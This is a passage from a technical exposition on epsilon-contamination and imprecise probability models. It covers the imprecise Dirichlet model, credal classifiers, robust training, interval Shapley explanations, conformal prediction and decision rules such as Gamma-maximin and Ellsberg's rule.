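These intervals for the next case measure only the influence of the prior, so they are still not confidence intervals for the true share of class one. The prior's influence shrinks like 1/n, while sampling error shrinks like 1/√n and is about ±0.09 with 100 cases. The same model can also give an interval for the true share. With s = 1, ten cases, and the other classes grouped together, the 95% interval is 0.35 to 0.93.

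The main attraction of the imprecise Dirichlet model is that its answers don't depend on how we divide the marbles into categories. A uniform prior gives red a probability of 0.25 if the categories are "red" and "other", 0.22 if they are red, blue and green, and 0.125 if there are ten colors. With s = 1, the imprecise Dirichlet model gives red a probability between 0.14 and 0.29 in all of these cases.

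### The dispute over s

The data do not determine s, and doubling it nearly doubles the width of the interval. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, sets out the main arguments for the two usual values, 1 and 2. One argument for s = 1 is that, with two categories, the model reproduces standard confidence limits, both for the true proportion and for the next observation. The argument for s = 2 is that the set should include the priors that other statisticians would use when they know nothing. With two categories, it then includes the uniform prior. When the categories are many possible values of a bounded quantity, it also includes a prior that is uniform for the quantity's mean.

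The second argument sets no upper limit on s as the number of categories grows. A uniform prior over a hundred categories requires s = 100, so ε would still be 0.5 after a hundred observations. Bernard considers that prior unreasonable when there are many categories, but the model was meant to avoid such judgments about priors. He described the problem as "not settled yet".

Engineers have reported the opposite problem, that s = 2 is too small. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) studies systems with backup components that may all fail together. In its example with four components, 35 of 36 recorded failures involved one component and one involved two. The engineers' prior probability that a failure would involve all four was 0.005. With s = 2, the 36 records reduce this probability by a factor of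 19, to 0.00026, even though we would expect no such failure in 36 records if the probability were 0.005.

Troffaes and colleagues propose asking the engineers how many single failures they would need to see before halving their upper probability of a multiple failure. An answer of ten gives s = 10. A similar question about surprising data gives s = 1. They use the range from 1 to 10, which puts the upper probability at 0.0011. Their objection applies to a version of the model that starts from narrow prior bounds. In Walley's original version, with t free and s = 2, the upper probability of a four-component failure would be 2/38, or about 0.053, which is not overconfident.

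Another popular rule is to choose s so that one observation halves the initial imprecision. For a category of marbles, this gives s = 1. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) applies the rule to a test of whether one quantity tends to be smaller than another, counting one observation of each, which gives s = √2 − 1, about 0.41. The rule therefore gives different values in different problems, and the paper concedes that the choice is subjective.

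None of these values protects against misrecorded observations. Some priors in the set assign probability close to 1 to the hypothesis that every marble is red. One blue marble normally rules out that hypothesis, but if there is any chance, however small, of recording a red marble as blue, no data set can rule it out. The bounds on the probability that the next marble is red then stay at 0 and 1, no matter how many marbles are drawn.

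### A guarantee against misleading results

In 2002, Walley instead chose ε so that the posterior probabilities would rarely mislead, whatever the truth. A p-value has a property of this kind. If a hypothesis is true, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 0.05. Walley found that if ε ≥ 10/19, or about 0.53, the upper posterior probability from a contaminated prior always has the same property, at least for values up to 0.1, the usual limit for calling a result significant.

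The proof is short. Write r for ε/(1 − ε), L(θ) for the likelihood and, as before, m for its average under the base prior. Huber's formula for posterior bounds gives the single value θ an upper probability of at least

rL(θ) / (m + rL(θ)).

If the upper probability is α or less, it follows that

L(θ) ≤ m × α / ((1 − α)r).

We now add up both sides of the inequality over all the data sets that would give θ an upper probability of α or less. The values of m for different data sets add up to at most 1, so the chance of seeing such data when θ is true is at most α/((1 − α)r). This bound is no larger than α if r ≥ 1/(1 − α). For this to hold for every α up to 0.1, r must be at least 10/9, which means ε ≥ 10/19. The guarantee extends to hypotheses that cover several values of θ, because such a hypothesis is at least as probable as each value it covers.

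The proof uses no details of the base prior or of how the data arose. The guarantee therefore holds even if researchers kept collecting data until the result looked impressive, a practice that invalidates an ordinary p-value. Walley showed that no smaller ε works in every case when the unknown quantity is continuous.

If θ has only two possible values and the base prior puts one half on each, ε = 1/19 is enough. Putting the free weight on one value gives it a prior probability of 10/19 against 9/19 for the other, the same 10 to 9 ratio that appears in the proof. The base prior already provides most of the protection. With ten possible values, the threshold rises to 0.47, close to the general one.

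Setting ε as high as 10/19 reduces power, the ability to detect that a hypothesis is false. Suppose six draws from the bag produce one red marble, and the hypothesis is that at least half the marbles are red. With a uniform base prior and this ε, the hypothesis has an upper probability of 0.458. The ordinary p-value is 0.109 if the plan was to draw six marbles, and 0.031 if it was to stop at the first red one. With one red marble in ten draws, the upper probability is still 0.112, and it takes about twelve draws with only one red to get below 0.05.

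In one clinical trial, all 11 patients on a new treatment had a successful outcome, and the only patient on the standard treatment did not. Statisticians proposed p-values from 0.00049 to 0.62, depending on how they accounted for the unusual design. A uniform prior gives a probability of 0.011 that the standard treatment is at least as good, which seems far too low with only one patient on that treatment. Walley's bound on this probability is 0.466, which is defensible given the evidence and doesn't depend on the design.

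Walley preferred a weaker guarantee. For yes-or-no data he recommended the two-category version of the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1. It keeps the p-value property for one-sided hypotheses, provided that an experiment that would stop at certain counts of successes and failures would also stop at any higher counts. One red marble in ten draws then gives 0.011 instead of 0.112, and the clinical trial gives 0.083. An ε above one half makes sense for an analyst who doesn't know how the data were collected.

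### Working backward from the conclusion

An analyst can avoid choosing ε by reporting the smallest value at which the conclusion changes, so that readers who disagree about ε can use the same report. The contract has a base average of 5 and a worst payoff of −20, so its lower expectation is 5(1 − ε) − 20ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.2. Anyone who thinks ε is below 0.2 can conclude that the contract is profitable on average.

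For the three-class prediction, class one stays the most probable under every distribution in the contamination class until ε reaches 1/3. The sample-size rule gives s = 5 for this ε, and five unseen cases, all in class two, would produce a tie at seven each. For the pump, suppose the engineer replaces the seal whenever the probability of a crack exceeds 0.4. After an alarm, the whole posterior range stays above 0.4 until ε reaches 0.29.

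Whether a tipping value of 0.2 is large depends on what epsilon represents, since 0.2 is a large share of misread dials but a modest amount of doubt about a guess. The tipping value is also sensitive to the worst case the analyst allows. Adding the earlier fourth class, with its payoff of −1000, lowers the contract's tipping value from 0.2 to 0.005, while restricting the contamination would raise it. A tipping value therefore means little unless the report also states which outcomes and contaminations the analyst allowed.

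### Whether sets of probabilities are more robust

Cattaneo (2013), in *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods*, disputes supporters' frequent claim that sets of probabilities are more robust than a single prior. A method is robust if small changes in its assumptions change its conclusions only slightly. Using a set requires fewer assumptions than picking one prior from it, and Cattaneo is willing to call the resulting bounds more credible. But the choice of set is also an assumption, and changing it can change the conclusion.

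In his example, six of seven trials succeeded, and someone must bet on the eighth at odds that make success the better bet only if its probability is above 0.8. A uniform prior gives success a probability of 0.778, which favors betting on failure. Jeffreys's prior, another standard choice, gives 0.8125, which favors betting on success, so the Bayesian answer is not robust to the choice of prior. With the imprecise Dirichlet model, someone who chooses the bet with the better worst case will choose success if s is below 4/3 and failure if it is above, so the two usual values, s = 1 and s = 2, lead to opposite bets.

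Cattaneo argues that allowing the answer "undecided" doesn't change the comparison, because a Bayesian can have that option too. If abstaining is worth 0.1, a Bayesian using Jeffreys's prior would also abstain, since the bet on success is worth only 0.06 under that prior.

Another of his examples concerns updating. A quantity is 1, 2 or 3, and we know only a lower bound on its average. We then learn that it isn't 2. If the lower bound was 1.99, it drops to 1, but if it was 2.01, it stays at 2.01. A contamination class doesn't jump like this as long as the base distribution gives the observed event positive probability, because ε′ then changes smoothly with ε.

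Cattaneo is right about decisions, since any method that must pick one of two bets will switch at some point, and his example is close to that point. The bounds change more gradually. Before updating, a change of 0.01 in ε moves a bound on a probability by at most 0.01. The sets for different values of s are nested, so a single value of s can mark the point where the priors stop agreeing. In the betting example, every prior in the set favors success as long as s is below 1/2 (ε below 0.067). Both s = 1 and s = 2 are above that limit, so an analyst who uses either should report that seven trials don't settle the bet.

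## Bounding machine-learning predictions from few training cases

A classifier reports probabilities such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in the same form whether it learned from ten cases or ten thousand. Putting a contamination class around the prediction is a simple way to add a margin for missing evidence. This requires only the reported probabilities and ε, so it works even when the classifier's internals and training data are secret.

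### Which classes remain

The procedure takes the class probabilities for a new case, forms the ε-contamination set around them for a chosen ε, and drops every class for which some other class is more probable under all distributions in the set. One or several classes may remain. Researchers call a classifier that can return several classes in this way a credal classifier.

The test for whether class i beats class j follows from the definition. Under a contamination with probabilities q, the gap between the two classes is (1 − ε)(pᵢ − pⱼ) + ε(qᵢ − qⱼ). The gap is smallest when the contamination puts all its weight on class j, and it then equals (1 − ε)(pᵢ − pⱼ) − ε. Class i therefore beats class j everywhere in the set if

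pᵢ − pⱼ > ε/(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.1, the required lead is 0.111. In the three-class example, class one leads class two by 0.5 and class three by 0.6, so only class one remains. If the prediction were (0.45, 0.40, 0.15), class one would lead class two by only 0.05, so both would remain. Class three would still drop out because it trails class one by 0.30.

Comparing intervals gives the same answer, because class i passes the test exactly when the lower end of its interval is above the upper end of class j's. This doesn't hold for every credal set. In the set of all mixtures of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), the intervals for class one (0.35 to 0.5) and class two (0.3 to 0.4) overlap, yet class one is more probable than class two in every member.

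When the probabilities are frequencies in n cases and ε = s/(n + s), the required lead is s/n, so class i passes the test if it leads class j by more than s cases. With s = 1, a lead of two cases is enough, whether the counts are 501 against 499 or six against four, even though a fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses 38% of the time.

Because these intervals leave out sampling error, the test detects little more than exact ties. For two classes, a lead that chance would produce only 5% of the time is about 1.64√n cases. This is 5.2 cases when n = 10 and 52 when n = 1,000, corresponding to ε = 0.34 and ε = 0.05. To match this lead, s would have to grow with n, but Utkin and colleagues follow Walley in keeping s independent of n.

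### How much contamination a prediction survives

*Robustness quantification* (2025) recommends reporting the value of ε at which the predicted class can change, instead of fixing ε in advance. Solving the test for ε gives Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the predicted class's probability minus the runner-up's. For (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), this is the 1/3 found earlier.

The formula can also distinguish between inputs that have identical class probabilities. In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) contaminate the joint distribution of classes and features, so Δ becomes a difference between joint probabilities. Suppose the class probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the classifier gives the input's combination of features probability 0.1. Then Δ = 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.05, and the predicted class stays the same until ε reaches 0.048. If the features have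 probability 0.01, it stays the same only until ε reaches 0.005. The threshold is lower because, as in dilation, observing rare features increases the possible weight of the contamination, here from 0.005 to 1/3.

Detavernier and De Bock also test a local version, which contaminates each of the small probability tables inside a classifier and keeps the classifier's structure. They apply both versions to naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, and to generative forests, which are probabilistic models related to random forests. On 14 public data sets, they discard the test cases with the lowest scores first and average the accuracy on the remaining cases over all rejection rates. They compare the results with those of six uncertainty measures, some of which use the predictions of ten models trained on resampled data.

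The local version gives the best ordering on 6 of the 14 data sets for naive Bayes and on 7 for generative forests. When Detavernier and De Bock cut the training data to 50 cases and corrupt each feature value with probability 0.2, the local version is best on 9 of the 14 data sets for naive Bayes. On one set of student grades, its average accuracy is 0.898, compared with 0.864 for the best uncertainty measure, but most margins are smaller.

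The joint version does much worse. On a heart-scan data set with 22 features and the full training data, its average accuracy is 0.57, while the best uncertainty measure reaches 0.95. This is probably because, with so many features, joint probabilities mostly reflect how common an input is and carry little information about which class is more probable. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) later extended the local version to total-variation and chi-squared neighborhoods. All these scores rank predictions by fragility, but they don't give the probability that a prediction is wrong.

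### Training for the worst case

Contamination can also enter while the classifier is learning. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the training cases. If a share ε of future cases may come from an unknown source, the formula for upper expectations gives a worst-case loss of

(1 − ε) × average loss + ε × largest loss.

Suppose one classifier has a loss of 0.1 on nine training cases and 2.0 on the tenth, while another has a loss of 0.4 on all ten. Ordinary training selects the first because its average loss is lower, at 0.29 compared with 0.4. With ε = 0.1, and the contamination limited to cases like those in the training data, worst-case training selects the second because its worst-case loss is 0.4, compared with 0.46 for the first.

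The second classifier is safer if the tenth case is a genuine example of something rare. If somebody mislabeled it, worst-case training has based the choice on a mistake. Robust estimation instead limits the influence of extreme cases. The worst-case formula therefore suits problems where the training data are clean but future data may be unreliable, and it can do harm when the training data contain errors.

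The largest loss also has to be finite. Classifiers usually train on log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. It is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 6.9 for 0.001, and it has no upper limit. A linear classifier bases its probabilities on a weighted sum of the features. If the features can take any value, any nonzero weight allows some future case to have an arbitrarily large loss. Worst-case training would therefore choose a linear classifier that ignores the features, since no other has a finite worst case.

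Chen and colleagues solve this by confining the contamination to a region that holds most of the data. They use part of the sample to fix the region's center and shape, and the rest to decide how large it must be. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality then gives a lower bound on how much of the distribution the region contains. This bound is weak for small samples. At 95% confidence, the region may leave out up to 19% of the distribution if fifty cases are used to set its size, and up to 43% if only ten are used.

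They tested the method on CivilComments, a large collection of online comments that a classifier must sort into two classes. They divided the comments into 16 groups by the identity mentioned and the correct label, and recorded the accuracy in the worst group. A classifier trained in the ordinary way was right on 89% of all comments but only 2% of the worst group. An existing method that guards against changes in the groups' proportions reached 77% and 46%. Adding contamination raised these to 83% and 52%, though random guessing would be right about 50% of the time in every group. Restricting the training data to the region without adding contamination did not help, so the gain did not come from dropping unusual comments.

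Support vector machines raise the same issues. They separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin, and their usual loss grows without limit in proportion to how far a case lies on the wrong side. A regularization penalty discourages complicated boundaries. *Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines* (2009) proved that large errors in a small fraction of the data hardly affect the result if this penalty stays fixed, but this protection disappears if the penalty shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

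A hard-margin support vector machine allows no training case on the wrong side, so outliers have more influence. *Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (2026) analyzes this problem for data with few cases and many features. Outliers in one class can shift the boundary toward a class while barely tilting it, so new cases from that class fall on the wrong side more often. With a small sample, a fixed penalty is therefore a sensible precaution whether or not the analyst uses a worst-case loss.

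### Labels that leave something open

So far every training case has had the same ε. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* gives each case its own ε, based on how much its annotators disagreed. If 35 of 50 annotators label an image "cat", the label becomes the set of all distributions that give "cat" a probability of at least 0.7. This set is the contamination class with ε = 0.3 whose base distribution puts all its probability on "cat".

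The network has two output layers, one trained on the worst-case loss over this set and the other on the best-case loss. Suppose an output layer gives probabilities of 0.8 for cat, 0.15 for dog and 0.05 for fox. In the worst case, the free 0.3 of probability goes to fox, for a log loss of 1.05. In the best case, it goes to cat, for a loss of 0.22. The prediction is the average of the two layers' outputs, and the distance between them measures how uncertain the prediction is.

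In a test with 10,000 training images and about 50 annotations per image, this network classified 87.0% of new images correctly, the same as an ensemble of five networks. Its stated probabilities were off by 2.9 percentage points on average, compared with 4.3 for the ensemble. A technique that takes less computation, randomly switching off parts of a network, was off by only 0.9 points but classified 85.6% of the images correctly.

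The paper's guarantee about future losses assumes that the true label distribution lies in the set, which in the example means that at least 70% of all possible annotators would say "cat". An observed share of 0.7 overstates the true share about half the time, so the assumption will often fail, though usually by a small amount. The guarantee also requires a cap on the log loss, which the paper gets by limiting the size of the network's outputs.

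### Explaining a prediction

Utkin and colleagues apply the contamination model to explanations of predictions. They start with SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the input features. It uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP adds the features in every possible order, using default values for those not yet added, and credits each feature with the average change it makes to the prediction.

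When the prediction is a list of class probabilities, the change in prediction needs a definition. Utkin and colleagues measure the distance between the prediction from the features added so far and the prediction from all the features, and credit a feature with the reduction in that distance. Measuring the distance between the predictions before and after adding the feature would be misleading, because a feature can move the prediction a long way without bringing it closer to the prediction from all the features.

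Suppose a two-class classifier uses temperature and pressure. It gives class one a probability of 0.5 with neither feature, 0.8 with temperature alone, 0.6 with pressure alone and 0.9 with both. The distance between two predictions is the difference in their probabilities of class one. Adding temperature first reduces the distance to the full prediction from 0.4 to 0.1, and adding it after pressure reduces the distance from 0.3 to 0, so temperature's Shapley value is 0.3. Pressure's is 0.1. The two values add up to 0.4, the distance between the prediction with no features and the full prediction.

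With ε = 0.1, the four probabilities become the intervals 0.45–0.55, 0.72–0.82, 0.54–0.64 and 0.81–0.91. The reduction in distance at each step now has a smallest and a largest possible value. Averaging the smallest values and the largest values separately gives a Shapley value between 0.12 and 0.37 for temperature and between −0.055 and 0.19 for pressure.

Although these intervals overlap, temperature's Shapley value exceeds pressure's by at least 0.08 if each of the four probabilities has to keep a single value throughout. Utkin and colleagues drop this requirement because it would make the optimization extremely difficult. Their calculation chooses distributions separately at each step, so the full prediction can be 0.81 in one step and 0.91 in the next. The ranking is therefore settled when the intervals don't overlap, and can still be settled when they do.

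For more than two classes, the method uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative probabilities of two distributions. Finding the smallest and largest values of a difference between two such distances is not a linear problem, but it becomes linear once we fix the class at which one of the distances has its largest gap and the direction of that gap. We fix these for the subtracted distance when finding the smallest difference, and for the other distance when finding the largest. With C classes there are 2(C − 1) combinations of class and direction, so the method solves that many small linear programs for each end of each reduction. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a linear quantity under linear constraints, which computers do quickly. With three classes and seven features, a full explanation takes about 3,600 linear programs.

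A last step can tighten the intervals. The Shapley values must add up to the total distance, which also lies in an interval, so no feature's value can exceed the largest possible total minus the sum of the other features' lower limits. A similar rule can raise the lower limits. In the example, the total lies between 0.26 and 0.46, and this step leaves the intervals unchanged.

Using cumulative probabilities causes two problems. The distance depends on the order of the classes, which is arbitrary for classes such as types of glass. And the linear programs limit the cumulative probabilities but not the probability of each class, so they allow distributions outside the contamination class. Around (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) with ε = 0.1, they would let the probability of class two fall to 0.08, although its true lower bound is 0.18. Adding a lower limit for each class would fix the second problem and keep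 the programs linear.

Utkin and colleagues tried the method on random forests of 100 trees. One data set, Seeds, has seven measurements on each of 210 wheat kernels from three varieties. For a randomly chosen kernel, groove length contributed most to the prediction. With ε = 0.15, the ranking of the features stayed almost the same, but the intervals now allowed for the possibility that another feature contributed most. The order was clearer for a second kernel.

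Contamination mattered more on the other data sets. For one protein in the Ecoli data (336 proteins in eight classes), the feature with the highest precise value had an interval entirely within the runner-up's. For a piece of glass, calcium had the highest precise value, but its interval was comparable to magnesium's.

These examples illustrate single cases and do not show that the intervals contain a correct value. The chosen ε is also very large for the amount of data. Even if all 210 kernels had been used for training, ε = 0.15 would correspond to s = 37 in the paper's rule. With s = 1, the rule gives ε = 0.005, and the intervals would be about thirty times narrower.

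### Hiding the data behind a network

Widening a prediction could also be used to conceal the data behind it. A hospital might publish a Bayesian network learned from patients' records, including its tables of conditional probabilities. Someone who knows a person's details can run a tracing attack to find out whether that person was among the patients. The attacker builds a second network from public data and checks whether the person's record is more probable under the hospital's network.

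The usual privacy defense is to add random noise to the tables, which can make the network's answers wrong. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* proposes publishing intervals that contain the original probabilities, so that calculations from them give correct but possibly wide bounds. It describes how to build the intervals by contaminating each table or by applying the imprecise Dirichlet model to the counts used to estimate it.

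The paper proves that the contaminated version offers no protection. If a table entry is 0.63 to 0.73, the width gives ε = 0.1, and dividing 0.63 by 0.9 recovers the original 0.7. The paper therefore tested only the imprecise Dirichlet version, on simulated networks of 10 to 50 variables. Tracing attacks succeeded less often when the intervals were wider, but raising s from 100 to 1,000 made little further difference.

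The paper assumes that this version is safe from such reconstruction as long as s stays secret. But the imprecise Dirichlet intervals are a contamination class around the observed frequencies, so an attacker can recover those frequencies from the lower bounds without knowing s. For example, counts of 7, 2 and 1 with s = 1 give lower bounds of 0.636, 0.182 and 0.091. Dividing each by their sum, 0.909, returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Knowing s would also reveal the number of patients, but the attack on the original network needs only the frequencies. The measured gains in privacy therefore hold only against an attacker who doesn't rescale the bounds this way.

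### Sets whose width depends on the input

Because of the same fixed shape, every input gets intervals of width ε, so the intervals can't show which predictions are doubtful. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, measure the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge as half the largest total-variation distance between two members of a set. This is always ε/2 for a contamination set. Their measure of total uncertainty is 1 minus the largest lower probability of any class. Here that is 1 − (1 − ε) × the highest predicted probability, so the measure ranks inputs as the highest predicted probability does without contamination.

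Many recent methods build the credal set from several trained models. An ensemble's credal set consists of all mixtures of its members' predictions. Suppose three models give class one probabilities of 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72 for one input, and 0.45, 0.70 and 0.95 for another. Both averages are 0.70, so contaminating them with ε = 0.1 gives the same interval, 0.63–0.73, for both inputs. The ensemble's intervals are 0.68–0.72 and 0.45–0.95, which shows that the training data determine the second prediction much less closely.

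González-García and colleagues tested their uncertainty measures on credal sets from ensembles, using 64 tabular and two image data sets. They discarded the most uncertain cases first and averaged the accuracy on the rest. On the 59 tabular data sets with at most ten classes, their measure of missing knowledge reached an average accuracy of 86.8%. An older measure reached 87.1% but took about 2,000 times as long, because it sums over every possible group of classes.

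Ensembles require training several models, and if those models make the same mistake, they produce a narrow set around a wrong answer. González-García and colleagues point out that a single badly calibrated member can distort the measures, because the set's extreme points determine those measures.

Other methods train one network to produce the credal set directly. Manchingal's *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) develops a network that assigns weights to groups of classes as well as to single classes, and the resulting intervals vary from input to input. The contamination model puts its spare weight only on the group of all classes, but this network can put weight on "cat or dog", which represents doubt between those two classes without adding doubt about the others. With ten classes there are 1,013 groups of two or more, so the network uses a selection, such as the 20 most useful. The thesis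 also covers networks that output intervals, and ensembles of networks that each output a credal set.

Contamination can still give different inputs intervals of different widths if ε depends on the evidence near each input. According to Utkin and colleagues, one of the first uses of imprecise probabilities in classification was in decision trees, which sort cases into groups called leaves and predict from the class proportions in each leaf. Setting n to the number of cases in the leaf gives smaller leaves wider intervals. There is no obvious way to count the relevant cases for a neural network.

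### What a stated coverage would require

None of these sets is guaranteed to contain the true class at a given rate. Contamination keeps the classes that could be the most probable, and the true class may not be among them. Even if (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is exactly right, a list containing only class one misses the true class 30% of the time. Conformal prediction, which works with almost any classifier, builds a list that contains the true class with a chosen frequency.

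Split conformal prediction requires labeled cases that the classifier didn't train on, called calibration cases. Each one gets a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to its true class. For 90% coverage with n calibration cases, the cutoff is the score at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. The prediction for a new case is a list of every class whose score is no higher than the cutoff. With nine calibration cases, the cutoff is the largest score. If that score is 0.85, the list includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. When the classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the list contains the first two.

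The guarantee assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, so its score is equally likely to fall at any position among all n + 1 scores. The classifier's probabilities needn't be accurate, though inaccurate ones make the lists longer. The contamination model has no comparable guarantee, because its bounds hold only if the assumed ε is large enough, and no calibration step checks that.

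Conformal prediction is also limited by small samples. With fewer than nine calibration cases, a 90% list has to include every class. With exactly nine, the 90% guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, but there is a 13% chance of drawing a sample that gives true coverage below 80%. The guarantee also averages over all inputs, so coverage may be 99% on easy cases and 60% on hard ones. Chen and colleagues also calibrate a score, as in conformal prediction, but they need a guarantee that holds with high confidence for the sample at hand, so their region requires many cases.

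The contamination model can be used to bound coverage when the symmetry fails. Suppose a share ε of the calibration cases is bad. A new case from the same mixture still has 90% coverage, so the coverage of good cases is at least (0.9 − ε)/(1 − ε), which is 89.5% for ε = 0.05. Coverage falls this low only if the bad cases have unusually low scores. Mislabeled cases tend to have high scores, which makes the lists longer and raises the coverage of good cases above 90%.

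Contamination after calibration does more damage. If 5% of future cases come from an unknown source and the lists miss the true class in all of them, coverage can fall to 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. Aiming for 94.7% coverage on clean data restores 90% overall but requires at least 18 calibration cases instead of nine.

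## Choosing actions with contaminated probabilities

When probabilities are known only to within a range, it may be unclear which action is best. Suppose the choice is between a sure payment of 3 and the contract that pays 10 if the new case belongs to class one, nothing for class two and −20 for class three. Under the base distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the contract pays 5 on average, so it is the better choice. With ε = 0.1, its average can be anything from 2.5 to 5.5, so either option could be better.

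### The cautious rule

The most common solution is to judge each act by its lower expectation and choose the act with the highest one. For a contamination class, the value of an act is then

(1 − ε)E0[u] + ε min u,

where u is the utility of the outcome (how much the person values it) and min u is the utility of the worst outcome the act can have. Statisticians call this rule Γ-maximin, and economists call it maxmin expected utility.

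If we treat the payoffs as utilities, the contract is worth 5(1 − ε) − 20ε = 5 − 25ε, and the sure payment is worth 3 for any ε. The contract is better only when ε is below 0.08. Under the sample-size rule ε = s/(n + s), this requires a base distribution based on at least 12 cases if s = 1, or at least 24 if s = 2.

### Rules that leave some acts unranked

Some people would rather leave the two acts unranked than rank them by their worst cases. Under maximality, a rule Walley favored, one act rules out another only if it has the higher average under every distribution in the class. The contract minus the sure payment gives 7, −3 and −23, so the contract rules out the sure payment if 2(1 − ε) − 23ε > 0, which again means ε below 0.08. Above that value, neither act rules out the other. The sure payment can never rule out the contract, because the contract has the higher average under the base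 distribution, which belongs to the class.

Comparing the ranges of two acts instead of the difference between them would fail to eliminate some inferior acts. With ε = 0.1, the contract's expected value ranges from 2.5 to 5.5, and adding a fee of 0.1 shifts that range to 2.4 to 5.4. The two ranges overlap, even though the contract without the fee is better by 0.1 under every distribution.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which keeps an act only if it is best under at least one distribution in the class. Suppose an event has a base probability of 0.5 and ε = 0.2, so its probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Ticket A pays 10 if the event happens, ticket B pays 10 if it doesn't, and a third act pays 4.5 for certain. At every probability in that range, at least one ticket has an expected payoff of 5 or more, so the third act is never best and E-admissibility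 drops it. Maximality keeps it because each ticket's expected payoff falls to 4 at one end of the range, so neither ticket is better throughout. The cautious rule chooses it because 4.5 is more than the 4 each ticket is worth in its worst case.

The result changes if the person can toss a fair coin to choose between the tickets, because the average is then 5 whatever the probability of the event. The coin toss ranks above 4.5 under the cautious rule, and maximality now rules out the third act too.

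The credal classifiers of the last section apply maximality to the choice of a class. The two rules agree there, because a class survives maximality only if it is the most probable one when the contamination puts all its weight on that class. If several acts survive and one must be chosen, the cautious rule can break the tie, at least when collecting more data is not an option, because the act it chooses always survives maximality.

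### A compromise from 1952

The cautious rule is older than Huber's model. In the 1940s Abraham Wald proposed minimax decisions, which minimize the worst-case risk, where risk is a procedure's average loss for a particular value of the unknown quantity. Minimax ignores what experience suggests about that quantity, while a Bayesian trusts the prior completely. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise. Among procedures whose largest risk exceeds the minimax risk by at most a chosen amount, they choose the one with the smallest average risk under a guessed prior.

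This turns out to be the same as guarding against a contaminated prior. If the prior can be any member of the contamination class around the guess, the worst average risk of a procedure is

(1 − ε) × average risk under the guess + ε × largest risk.

If a procedure minimizes this sum, any other procedure whose largest risk is no greater must have at least as high an average risk, since otherwise its sum would be smaller. Hodges and Lehmann would therefore choose the same procedure if they set their limit at its largest risk. A stricter limit corresponds to a larger ε. Hodges and Lehmann's paper came out eight years before Tukey's survey.

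In the normal example, the base prior has mean 0 and variance 2, and the reading x has an error variance of 1. The Bayesian estimate is 2x/3, and its average squared error under the prior is 0.67. If the true value is 10, the average squared error is 11.6, and it grows without limit as the true value moves away from 0. Using x as the estimate gives an average squared error of 1 for every true value, which is the minimax value.

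Koenker and Gu derive a simple compromise by applying Huber's clipping to the distribution of the readings, a rule that Bradley Efron and Carl Morris had proposed decades earlier. With ε = 0.1, the estimate is 2x/3 when x is within 1.97 of zero, and beyond that it is the reading moved toward zero by 0.66. For a reading of 5, it is 4.34 instead of the 3.33 that 2x/3 would give. The rule limits the largest error to 1.43, and its average error under the prior is 0.70, only about 5% more than the Bayesian minimum.

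The exact Hodges–Lehmann rule contaminates the prior instead of the readings, and it behaves like a smoother version of the clipped rule. Koenker and Gu give an example where the difference matters. The prior puts half its weight on −1 and half on 1, and the true value is known to lie between them. The Bayesian estimate is already minimax here, with a largest error below 0.5, so the exact rule doesn't change it. The clipped rule does change it, which raises the largest error above 0.62.

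If the prior instead puts probability 1/2 on each of −2 and 2, and the true value can be any number, the Bayesian estimate always lies between −2 and 2, so its error has no upper limit. With ε = 0.2, both compromises limit the error to about 1.67.

Koenker and Gu focus mainly on empirical Bayes estimates, whose prior is estimated from the data. These estimates do well on average but can be badly wrong for an unusual individual, because they pull everyone toward the group. In a simulation with true values spread evenly between 0 and 3, Koenker and Gu contaminate the estimated prior with ε = 0.1. This mostly affects the tails, so estimates for typical people barely change, while estimates for people with outlying readings stay closer to those readings.

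### Ellsberg's rule and the economists

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, reached the same formula by studying how people choose. Anyone who obeys Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice acts as if maximizing expected utility under a single probability distribution. Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people knowingly violate them when information is scanty or unreliable. His *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms* gives a rule that fits their choices, in which they maximize ρ times the expected payoff under their best guess plus 1 − ρ times the minimum, where ρ expresses their confidence in the guess. In the full rule, the minimum is the lowest expected payoff under any distribution the person still considers reasonable. If the person considers all distributions reasonable, this is the cautious rule with ε = 1 − ρ.

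Whether the set includes all distributions matters a lot, as Ellsberg's best-known example shows. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people prefer a $100 prize for drawing red to the same prize for drawing black, but they also prefer the prize for drawing black or yellow to the prize for drawing red or yellow. No single distribution fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more probable than black and the second implies the reverse.

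Arbitrary contamination does not explain these choices either. With a base distribution of one third for each color and ε = 0.2, the cautious rule values a bet on red or on black at $26.67 and a bet on any pair of colors at $53.33, so it ranks the two options equally in both choices. In general, the rule ranks bets on uncertain events exactly as the base distribution does, because it scales all their probabilities by the same factor. Caution can change the ranking only when one option guarantees a higher minimum payoff than the other.

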